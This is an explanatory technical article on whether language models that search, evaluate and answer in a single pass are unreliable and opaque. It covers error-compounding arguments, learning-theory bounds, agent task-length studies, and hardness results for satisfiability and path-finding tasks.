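# Search, evaluation and output in single-pass language models: does combining them make answers unreliable and opaque?

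## What does it mean to search, evaluate and answer in a single pass?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. To answer a question, a chatbot has to find a possible answer, judge whether it is right, and state it. A language model usually does all three with the same computation, which it repeats for every small piece of text it writes. Older AI programs, especially chess programs, used different procedures for these tasks. Several prominent researchers think that combining them makes a language model's answers unreliable and its reasons hard to inspect.

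### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, or short runs of digits. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the Transformer, in which each layer first lets every position in the text draw information from earlier positions and then processes each position separately. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists 96 layers for the largest GPT-3 model and 126 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

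A program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A model that works this way is autoregressive: each token depends on the tokens before it. If $q$ is the question and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of next-token probabilities:

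$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts. So writing from left to right does not in itself rule out any answer. Any difficulty lies in computing each token's probability. To give the first token the correct probability, the network has to account for everything that token commits the rest of the answer to, in one forward pass.

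### Finding the factors of 8,051

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. They can try the primes in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, until they reach the twenty-third prime, 83, which divides 8,051 exactly. The other number is 97. Search is going through candidates and comparing them. Evaluation is judging a candidate, which is easy here because checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The output is the answer the person finally gives.

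Someone with practice may factor 8,051 more quickly by noticing that it is 49 short of 8,100, which makes it 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This is a heuristic, a learned shortcut that suggests an answer without comparing alternatives. It works well for 8,051, but starting from 8,100 doesn't help factor 8,057, which is 7 × 1,151.

Now take a language model that answers directly, with no written working. Its answer has the probability

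$$P(\text{83} \mid q) \cdot P(\times \mid q, \text{83}) \cdot P(\text{97} \mid q, \text{83}, \times)$$

Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the first factor, because once the model has written "83", a division gives 97. The model must write "83" before the text contains any product to check, and if it writes "81" instead, no second number can make the answer correct. The layers may do some useful arithmetic before "83" appears, though how much is a question for experiments. But a model that answers directly cannot write 83 as a trial, multiply to check it, and then change it.

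The order of writing can therefore change how hard a task is. *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A model asked for two large random primes followed by their product only has to choose the primes and multiply them. If it has to write the product first, it must then factor that number, because it has nowhere to keep the primes except in its output. (A Transformer reuses its internal activations from earlier positions, but these are determined by the tokens already there, so they cannot hold a random choice that the model never wrote down.) The essay does not present this as a barrier to human-level AI, since there are simple ways around it, such as letting the model write hidden tokens.

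Engineers also use "search" to mean the choice of tokens. In that sense, as Xiao and Zhu explain, the program looks for the continuation that the model gives the highest total probability. It scores text by this probability and does not check whether 83 × 97 equals 8,051, so a common mistake can score very well.

### How an AlphaZero-style program divides the work

People usually contrast single-pass language models with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The list $\mathbf{p}$ gives each move a probability, and the number $v$ estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. People often call the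 part that proposes moves the policy network and the part that scores positions the value network.

A procedure outside the network, called Monte Carlo tree search, compares the moves. It follows many lines of play forward from the current position. At each step it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy rates as probable, and that have so far led to positions with high values. The search visits good moves more often as it continues, and the program chooses its move from the visit counts. The program can therefore reject a natural-looking move when the search finds a strong reply. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

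Proposing and evaluating moves are less separate in AlphaZero than the usual account suggests. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the policy and the value as two "heads" on a single network, so largely the same weights propose moves and judge positions. The value is also only an estimate, whereas multiplying 83 by 97 is a conclusive check. But unlike a language model answering directly, AlphaZero has a step that compares candidates before committing to one.

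Training then feeds the results of the search back into the network. DeepMind's researchers adjusted the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the move probabilities that the search arrived at. The first term pulls the value towards the result, the second pulls the policy towards the verdict of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Over time the network learns to suggest in one forward pass roughly what the search needed many passes to find.

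In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the two ways of getting an answer direct and amortised optimisation. In direct optimisation, a system works out the best response to each new problem as it comes, by comparing options against some objective. Tree search is the standard example, and trying the primes one by one is another. In amortised optimisation, a system learns from a large set of solved problems to map a problem straight to a solution. Training takes a lot of computation, but each new answer then takes only a forward pass, so the training computation is spread over all the answers, hence "amortised". A language model that answers in a single pass is using amortised optimisation.

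Even with unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would find the best prediction of what solutions look like that its training data allows. Millidge's example is chess, where a tree search needs the rules and a great deal of computation, while an amortised player needs millions of games to train on. Most practical systems, such as AlphaZero, mix the two, and *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on the essay, treats them as ends of a spectrum. A sharp division would misclassify networks that have learned to imitate a search.

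In habryka and dxu's dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu points out that one forward pass of AlphaZero's network yields only probabilities for the next move, but that the network learned them from a real search, so its layers probably do something like looking beyond that move.

### Three meanings of "one pass"

People who argue about what a model can do "in one pass" may have quite different things in mind.

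In the narrowest sense, a single pass is one forward pass, which produces one token. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, however much it does in parallel. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit by counting the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a model can carry out between readable outputs. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the chain is at most 4,490 operations long in the smallest model examined and 11,662 in the largest. The criticisms that apply to this sense are that a forward pass has too little room for search and that nobody can simply read what happens inside it. Millidge likewise thinks that a pass of fixed length, without loops or branching, makes a powerful internal search hard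 to build, but allows that a network might learn a simple iterative procedure.

"One pass" can also mean generating an answer of many tokens without written working or revision. This is called single-pass generation, a slightly misleading name because an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, object that the model cannot revise earlier decisions in the light of later ones, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that small errors compound as the text grows. Wyatt and colleagues also cite evidence that the inner layers represent several tokens ahead, which would mean that the problem lies partly in how the model has to write rather than in the network.

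Finally, the model can sample a long chain of thought in one go. It can write that 79 leaves a remainder of 72, move on to 83, find that 83 works, and only then answer. The text contains a search even though nobody has resampled or edited anything. The limit on a single forward pass no longer determines what the model can do, because each written token carries intermediate results into the next pass. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open mathematical problem "in one shot". The readable text also matters for inspection. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a measure by which an entire run of ordinary written reasoning has the same opaque depth as one forward pass. Models that reason in internal vectors instead of words are an exception,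 since their hidden steps add up.

A long chain of thought leaves two worries unresolved. First, the language model still evaluates its own candidates and may favour the one it generated first. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers an idealised model in which the first guess shapes all later reasoning, making the chain "a constrained trajectory rather than a free search". But this result rests on the assumption that a language model is unlikely to contradict its first guess, and how unlikely that is depends on training. Second, the text may not show how the language model reached its answer. Xiao and Zhu note that the decision may already have formed in the hidden layers within the first few tokens.

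### The critics and their claims

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says "There's no search in a pure LLM" and calls for one component to generate candidates and another to evaluate them. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and his student Edward Hu object in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that a language model's knowledge of the world and its machinery for answering questions "are one and the same". They want to split the two into separate components that learn at the same time. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies planning, wants language models to propose plans and outside checkers to verify them. Eric Drexler, who writes on the design of AI systems, favours separate components for proposing, judging and acting.

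Their criticism makes separate claims about reliability and opacity, and either could be true without the other. The reliability claim is that combining search, evaluation and output makes correct answers less frequent, or less stable across repeated tries and small changes to the question. The opacity claim is that combining them makes it harder to find out why a system gave an answer. A design might be reliable but opaque, or the reverse. For example, AlphaZero's visit counts show which moves it compared, but not why its network gave a position a high value.

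The causal claim, that the coupling itself produces both problems, is by far the hardest to test. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that some critics of current models blame the architecture and others the training. Suppose a model answers that 8,051 is 71 × 113, which is in fact 8,023. It may have had too few layers to work through the primes, its training may have rewarded likely text over correct text, or it may lack the arithmetic. If the same model succeeds when it writes out its trial divisions, that does not show that the coupling was at fault, because writing them out also gives the model far more computation. A better test would compare two systems with the same knowledge and amount of computation, only one of which separates proposing answers from judging them.

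## Do errors compound because each token is fixed before the whole is judged?

Yann LeCun's argument that small errors compound, because a model cannot take back a token, comes with a formula. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a small subtree inside it. Each new token has some probability $e$ of leaving the subtree, so an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

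$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

LeCun adds on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He means redesigning the system to work out its whole answer by optimisation before putting it into words.

At $e = 0.01$, half of all answers have gone wrong by about token 69, because $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$, and only about 4 in 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens are correct. Cutting $e$ to 0.001 moves the halfway point to about token 693 and raises the share of correct 1,000-token answers to 37%. A model would need an error rate of about 1 in 9,500 tokens to get 90% of 1,000-token answers right.

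*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by the same algebra, small gains in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model with accuracy $p$ per step can complete about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps before its success rate drops to $s$. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task about ten times longer.

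Chatbots now write coherent answers of several thousand tokens, so either $e$ has become extremely small or the formula is incomplete.

### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent of each other, and that no error can be repaired. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that by September 2025 his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors".

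Independence matters less than it seems to, though. Let $e_i$ be the probability that token $i$ leaves the set of correct answers, given that all the tokens before it were fine. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - e_i)$$

and this holds however the errors depend on each other. If $e_i$ never drops below 0.01, success falls at least as fast as $0.99^n$. Long answers can only stay reliable if $e_i$ shrinks as the text grows, and shrinks fast enough. With $e_i = 0.01/i^2$, for example, the product levels off at about 98% and stays there.

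There is some reason to expect shrinkage, since much of a text follows from what came before, as 97 follows from 83 in the factoring example. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this into a formula with two error rates, a high one for $k$ key tokens and a very low one for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

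Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 4 times in 100,000 if every token carries that risk. But if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the total, $n$, which would make the decline slower. They have not fitted the formula to data, so this remains a hypothesis.

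LeCun accepts that developers can lower $e$ on common questions, which might make up 80% of what people ask, by fine-tuning (training the model further on good answers). He says the problem is the enormous number of prompts unlike anything in training. He may well be right, but that problem concerns what the model has learned, and a separate learned evaluator could also fail on questions unlike its training data.

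### What changes if a model can recover

LeCun defines an error as a step outside the set of correct answers, so whether an error can be repaired depends on which texts count as correct. A wrong first factor of 8,051 makes a direct answer wrong, but a model that writes out its working can still reject that factor and end with a correct answer.

Miranda proposes a rival to LeCun's formula in which the text moves between two states, on track and off track. Let $a$ be the probability of going off track at each token and $b$ the probability of getting back. If $p_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ tokens, then

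$$p_{t+1} = (1 - a)\,p_t + b\,(1 - p_t)$$

and, for a text that starts on track,

$$p_t = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}(1 - a - b)^t$$

Setting $b = 0$ recovers LeCun's formula. With $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$, the last term shrinks by about a fifth at every token and is almost zero after 20 tokens. From then on the model is on track $0.2/0.21 \approx 95\%$ of the time, whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000.

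This 95% is the chance of being on track at a given moment. But the chance of having written 1,000 tokens without a single slip is still 4 in 100,000, so recovery helps only where later text can undo the damage. An essay can still be good despite a clumsy sentence, and a derivation can still be correct if the writer notices a wrong line and redoes the step. But a number with the wrong leading digit or a program with a faulty line stays wrong unless someone can go back and edit it.

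Most real tasks probably contain slips of both kinds. Suppose that one slip in ten is fatal and the model recovers from the others as before:

| Assumption, with a 1% chance of a slip at each token | On track at token 10 | At token 100 | At token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 20% chance of recovery at each token | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| The same, but one slip in ten is fatal | 95% | 87% | 37% |

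If a few errors can't be corrected later, the exponential decay returns, but with a half-life of about 720 tokens instead of 69. The reliability of long answers therefore depends mainly on the rate of these uncorrectable errors.

Miranda suggests fitting both models to the success rates of a language model that works with an external proof checker, which helps it recover from errors by rejecting bad steps. The post reports no results from this test. Language models also seem to have become better at recovering by themselves. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at the evaluation group METR read transcripts of AI agents and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, whereas older ones repeated failed actions.

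### How training affects the error rate

LeCun's formula takes $e$ as given, but learning theorists have studied where it comes from. They use an older problem called behaviour cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions one step at a time. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the experts are the people who wrote the training text and each action is a token.

The standard worry about behaviour cloning resembles LeCun's. A car trained on recordings of a good driver drifts slightly into a position the driver was never in, handles it badly and drifts further. In the classic analysis, the total loss could grow with the square of the number of steps.

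Foster, Block and Misra proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that this growth is avoidable with the loss that language models normally use, the negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct token. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for text. Let $\pi^\star$ be the true distribution that the training texts come from, $\Pi$ a finite set of models that training can choose among, $n$ the number of training texts (no longer the number of tokens), and $\hat\pi$ the model that training picks. If $\Pi$ contains $\pi^\star$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

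$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^\star) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole texts, which is zero when they are identical. On any score between 0 and 1, the model's texts average at most $D_H$ below texts from the true source. The length of the texts does not appear in the bound. With $2^{1000}$ possible models and a million training texts, the shortfall is below 0.04 with 99% probability, whether the texts are 100 tokens long or 100,000.

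By the chain rule, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text. Next-token training therefore compares models by the probability they assign to whole texts, even though each model writes one token at a time. Longer texts also provide more tokens to learn from, and the model uses the same weights at every position. The error per token can therefore shrink as texts get longer, whereas LeCun's formula holds it constant. If a model needed a separate rule for each position, the guarantee would get worse with length.

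The guarantee only compares the model with the source of its training texts, so a model trained on faulty proofs will write faulty proofs. It also covers only texts of the length seen in training. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the gap between the imitator and the expert it copied did not grow as the task got longer. Their simplified language experiments gave mostly similar results, though they call these "more nuanced".

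They account for recovery by measuring how much worse one wrong action can make the outcome if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When that effect is small, a learner that can ask the expert what to do after its own mistakes also avoids the quadratic growth.

The condition that $\Pi$ contains the true distribution is hard to meet, because a network of limited size can't be expected to match the distribution of all text on the internet exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the condition fails and the best available model is at a squared distance of only $\varepsilon^2$ from the true distribution. In these cases, ordinary next-token training picks a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the length of the text, until it reaches a ceiling. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001 and the text has 1,000 tokens, training may choose a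 model with a squared distance on the order of 0.1. They also prove that any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can lead to a squared distance larger than the best available by a factor proportional to $H$.

The better model in these cases also writes one token at a time, so they don't vindicate LeCun. The fault lies in how training chooses between models. The training data contain enough information to choose the better one, but the known method for doing so needs an impractical kind of optimisation. Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for a simple family of models with fixed features, no efficient algorithm can keep the lost factor constant as texts get longer.

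These are worst cases and do not show that any actual language model loses so much. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, often rewarding a whole answer for being correct. This reward is not a sum of losses on separate tokens, so the impossibility result for next-token objectives does not apply to it.

### Do models make more mistakes as they go on?

Length and difficulty usually rise together, so a fair test has to lengthen a task without making its steps harder. Sinha and colleagues did this with a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to a set of common five-letter words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

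Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. Because the error rate rose, the models did worse than a constant $e$ would predict.

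To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the invented answers were all correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the further their accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

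Similarly, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predict the last digit of a product more accurately when they are given the correct earlier digits than when they have to write the whole product, even though the last digit depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied. On repetitive tasks, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that after somewhere between 10 and 300 items, accuracy starts to fall faster than it would if errors were independent. This happens at lengths far below what the models can take in.

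Self-conditioning is the best evidence that committing to tokens does harm, because the model's own output becomes misleading input. But Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. These models also write one token at a time, so writing from left to right is not enough to produce the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation. Another possibility is that removing the reasoning from earlier turns lets each turn start afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without written reasoning.

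*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that reliability falls with the number of facts or sub-steps a model has to combine, which suggests that length may not be the right thing to count. On questions that need only one fact, most models do well with up to about 4,000 tokens of text. But this concerns text the model reads, and a model that copes well with a long document could still make more errors as its answer gets longer.

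### Success against task length in AI agents

AI agents, which use software tools and see the results, provide data on much longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a curve of the same shape as LeCun's fitted METR's results on 170 tasks reasonably well, with human minutes in place of tokens. On that curve, an agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

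Under this model, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's own paper puts the 80% length at between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% length across models.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant half-life model. It used a more flexible curve, $S(t) = \exp(-(t/s)^k)$, in which the failure rate is constant at $k = 1$ and falls over time when $k$ is smaller. The fitted $k$ was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, so agents seemed to become less likely to fail the further they got. The choice of curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. At $k = 0.6$, a task that an agent completes 99% of the time has to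 be about 1,160 times shorter than one it completes half the time, compared with 69 times under a constant failure rate. METR's own curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% length 20 times higher than the $k$ curve does. Ord concludes that nobody really knows what the 99% length is.

The failure rate may appear to fall only because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Nearly all the successes on long tasks will be on easy ones, so the overall failure rate will appear to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the kind of curve Ord relied on is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task.

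Running the same agent on the same task several times is more informative because it shows how much tasks differ. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao finds no evidence that failure rates fall as a task proceeds, but does find signs that they rise for several of the strongest models. This reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic, $x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$, in which each value depends on the one before. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, reasoning in writing, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to 96 than when it ended at 48. Compounding cannot explain these gaps,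 because errors had the same number of steps to build up in both versions. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half.

In a further experiment, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The error rate went back to that of a short chain. Outside an experiment, though, somebody has to make sure the 24th value is correct before the model restarts from it.

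## Are there answers that are easy to check but that one pass cannot produce?

The factors of 8,051 are easier to check than to find, but a model that answers directly has to write the first factor before it can check anything. For some questions, finding an answer is so much harder than checking one that, if a standard assumption in computer science holds, no language model of manageable size can get the probabilities of the answer's first symbol right.

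### Formulas and their solutions

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved this using logical formulas such as

$$\varphi = (A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

Each variable is either true (1) or false (0), and the symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The assignment 1101 satisfies the formula because $A_1$ is true, which makes both brackets true. Checking an assignment takes one reading of the formula, but finding one that satisfies it can take far longer, because $n$ variables allow $2^n$ assignments and every known method needs exponential time on the hardest formulas.

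Now imagine a collection of texts, each consisting of a formula followed by one of its satisfying assignments, with all the satisfying assignments of a formula equally likely. A short program can tell whether a text belongs to the collection. But a model that writes such texts from left to right needs the probability of each digit in turn. The formula above has 11 satisfying assignments and 8 of them begin with 1, so

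$$P(1 \mid \varphi) = \frac{8}{11}$$

Getting this number exactly right amounts to knowing what share of the solutions begin with 1.

Even finding out whether the probability that the first digit is 1 is zero can be as hard as solving a formula. Take any formula $\varphi$ and put a new variable $B$ in front of it to make $\lnot B \lor \varphi$. The new formula always has a solution, because setting $B$ to 0 makes it true. But it has a solution beginning with 1 exactly when $\varphi$ has a solution. So if a model gave the right probability for the first digit, we could use it to tell whether $\varphi$ has a solution.

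The proof assumes that the model spends at most polynomial time on each symbol, as a Transformer does, and that its number of parameters grows at most polynomially with the length of the text. It also assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide which formulas have solutions, even with a polynomial-sized crib sheet for each length of formula. Most computer scientists believe this second assumption, which is written $\text{NP} \not\subseteq \text{P/poly}$. The trained weights correspond to the crib sheet, and the assumption covers every possible crib sheet of that size, so more training data or a longer training run can't help. An exponentially large model could avoid the problem by storing all the answers in a table.

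Approximate probabilities don't help either. No such model can always get within a fixed factor of the right values, even if it uses random numbers. Language models usually give every text some probability above zero, and Lin and colleagues prove that a model of this kind must rate some impossible text at least as highly as some possible one. The probability of a whole text therefore can't serve as an exact check, although a few lines of ordinary code can do the checking. (The same model might still check well if someone put a formula and an assignment in its prompt and asked whether they match, because that is an easy question.)

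A separate search would not remove this limit, because any polynomial-time generator that always found a solution when one existed would be a fast algorithm for satisfiability. This holds whether the generator is a single network or a tree search with a perfect checker. The theorem concerns the worst case as texts grow longer. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most collections of easily checked texts are subject to the same limit. The answer seems to depend on how hard such problems are on average.

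Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove roughly the reverse, that the network's work can be easy while the search outside it is hard. For example, a model could write four random binary digits as an assignment for the formula above, then stop if they satisfy it, or add one of two extra symbols at random before stopping if they don't. Every next-token probability is easy to compute. Each text with a satisfying assignment has probability 1/16 and each of the others has 1/32, so the most probable text contains a solution. A program that could always find a model's most probable text could therefore solve satisfiability. They also show that drawing exact samples from a model under a condition on the finished text, such as a fixed length, is at least as hard in the worst case. This may be part of why chatbots miss a requested syllable count by one.

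A model can get around the theorem by writing hidden tokens first, as with the two primes and their product. It could write an assignment, then a formula that the assignment satisfies, and show only the formula. But this only works for formulas that the model makes up itself, so solving a formula that someone else supplies still takes time. Models that score whole texts instead of single symbols also get around the theorem, but sampling from them is hard.

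### How many steps fit into one forward pass?

The theorem allows any polynomial amount of work per symbol. An actual Transformer can do much less, because a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network to find paths in 16-node trees, and it solved 99.7% of trees it had not seen. They found from its activations that it started at the goal and climbed one level per layer. The first layer had to read in the edges, so the network could climb at most five levels this way. For longer paths, it also climbed from other nodes at the same time and joined the partial paths.

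Joining pieces of a path can reach much further than climbing. If one layer has found which nodes are reachable within four steps of every node, the next can join two of these stretches to cover eight. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a Transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead in a graph, or 129 steps for 10 layers. A model with a hundred layers therefore has more than enough depth for any realistic graph, provided the layers are wide enough to hold the results.

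Other problems are harder to split into parts. Suppose someone squares a number, divides by a large number whose factors nobody knows, and keeps the remainder, then does the same to that remainder, and so on a million times. Nobody knows a way to get the final remainder much faster than doing the squarings one after another, however many computers share the work. A network with a hundred layers would almost certainly have to write down intermediate results.

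Writing intermediate steps down removes the depth limit. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2024 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a Transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using roughly one token per step of the machine. A chain of polynomial length can therefore carry out any polynomial-time computation, but nothing beyond that, because producing each token takes only polynomial time. The satisfiability result therefore still applies to written reasoning. A model can try assignments one after another in its chain of thought, but on the hardest formulas the chain may have to be exponentially long.

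These proofs show that suitable weights exist. They don't show that training will find them.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task to separate what a network can do from what it learns. A path-star graph has a central node with $d$ arms of equal length. The model sees the edges in random order, then the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small case with two arms, where the start is 7 and the goal is 5:

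$$1 \to 5,\quad 7 \to 3,\quad 9 \to 4,\quad 7 \to 8,\quad 3 \to 9,\quad 8 \to 1$$

The answer is 7, 8, 1, 5. The only choice is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 8. Working backwards from 5 makes that choice easy, because only 1 leads to 5 and only 8 leads to 1.

Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens. To predict 1, the model is given the path 7, 8 and only has to look up the edge that starts at 8. The same lookup works for every node except the one after the start. The model learns this lookup quickly, and from then on it learns nothing from those tokens about working back from the goal.

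That leaves one token, the first node of the arm, from which the model can learn the whole backward procedure. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is very hard because only the fully correct procedure predicts that node better than chance. If there are 10 candidate operations for each of 5 steps, that is one combination in 100,000. Partly correct procedures get no credit, so the model can't learn the solution gradually.

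The models behaved as this account predicts. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small Transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and a non-Transformer network called Mamba on 200,000 graphs, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models were right about $1/d$ of the time, as often as if they had picked an arm at random. When the experimenters supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The compounding errors LeCun describes did not cause these failures, because the models went wrong at the first choice.

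Two changes to training removed the failure in at least some cases. The first replaced the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was too hard for most of the graphs, but the models learned the task on some easier ones. They learned to predict the later nodes before the earlier ones, as one would expect if they were working back from the goal. The second change was to ask for the path in reverse, from goal to start. Each step is then a simple lookup, and even small models trained from scratch learned the task.

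Models can also learn the star-graph task with other training objectives. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, a 2026 paper, reports success when a model learns to predict several future tokens at once. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, and these models solved nearly all the path-star graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the original failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

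But next-token training can also succeed if the task changes a little. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got small models to learn the task by hiding some of the earlier answer tokens, varying the length of the arms, or sometimes making the target a node partway along the arm instead of the one at its end. A nearby target gives the model an easy version of the problem, and the model can then extend the same procedure to more distant targets. Some of these changes leave the lookup shortcut available, so the shortcut can't fully explain why models fail on the original task. Frydenlund thinks the original task gives models no way to learn the procedure in parts. This would also explain why Brinkmann and colleagues had no trouble with next-token training, since their trees contained paths of many lengths.

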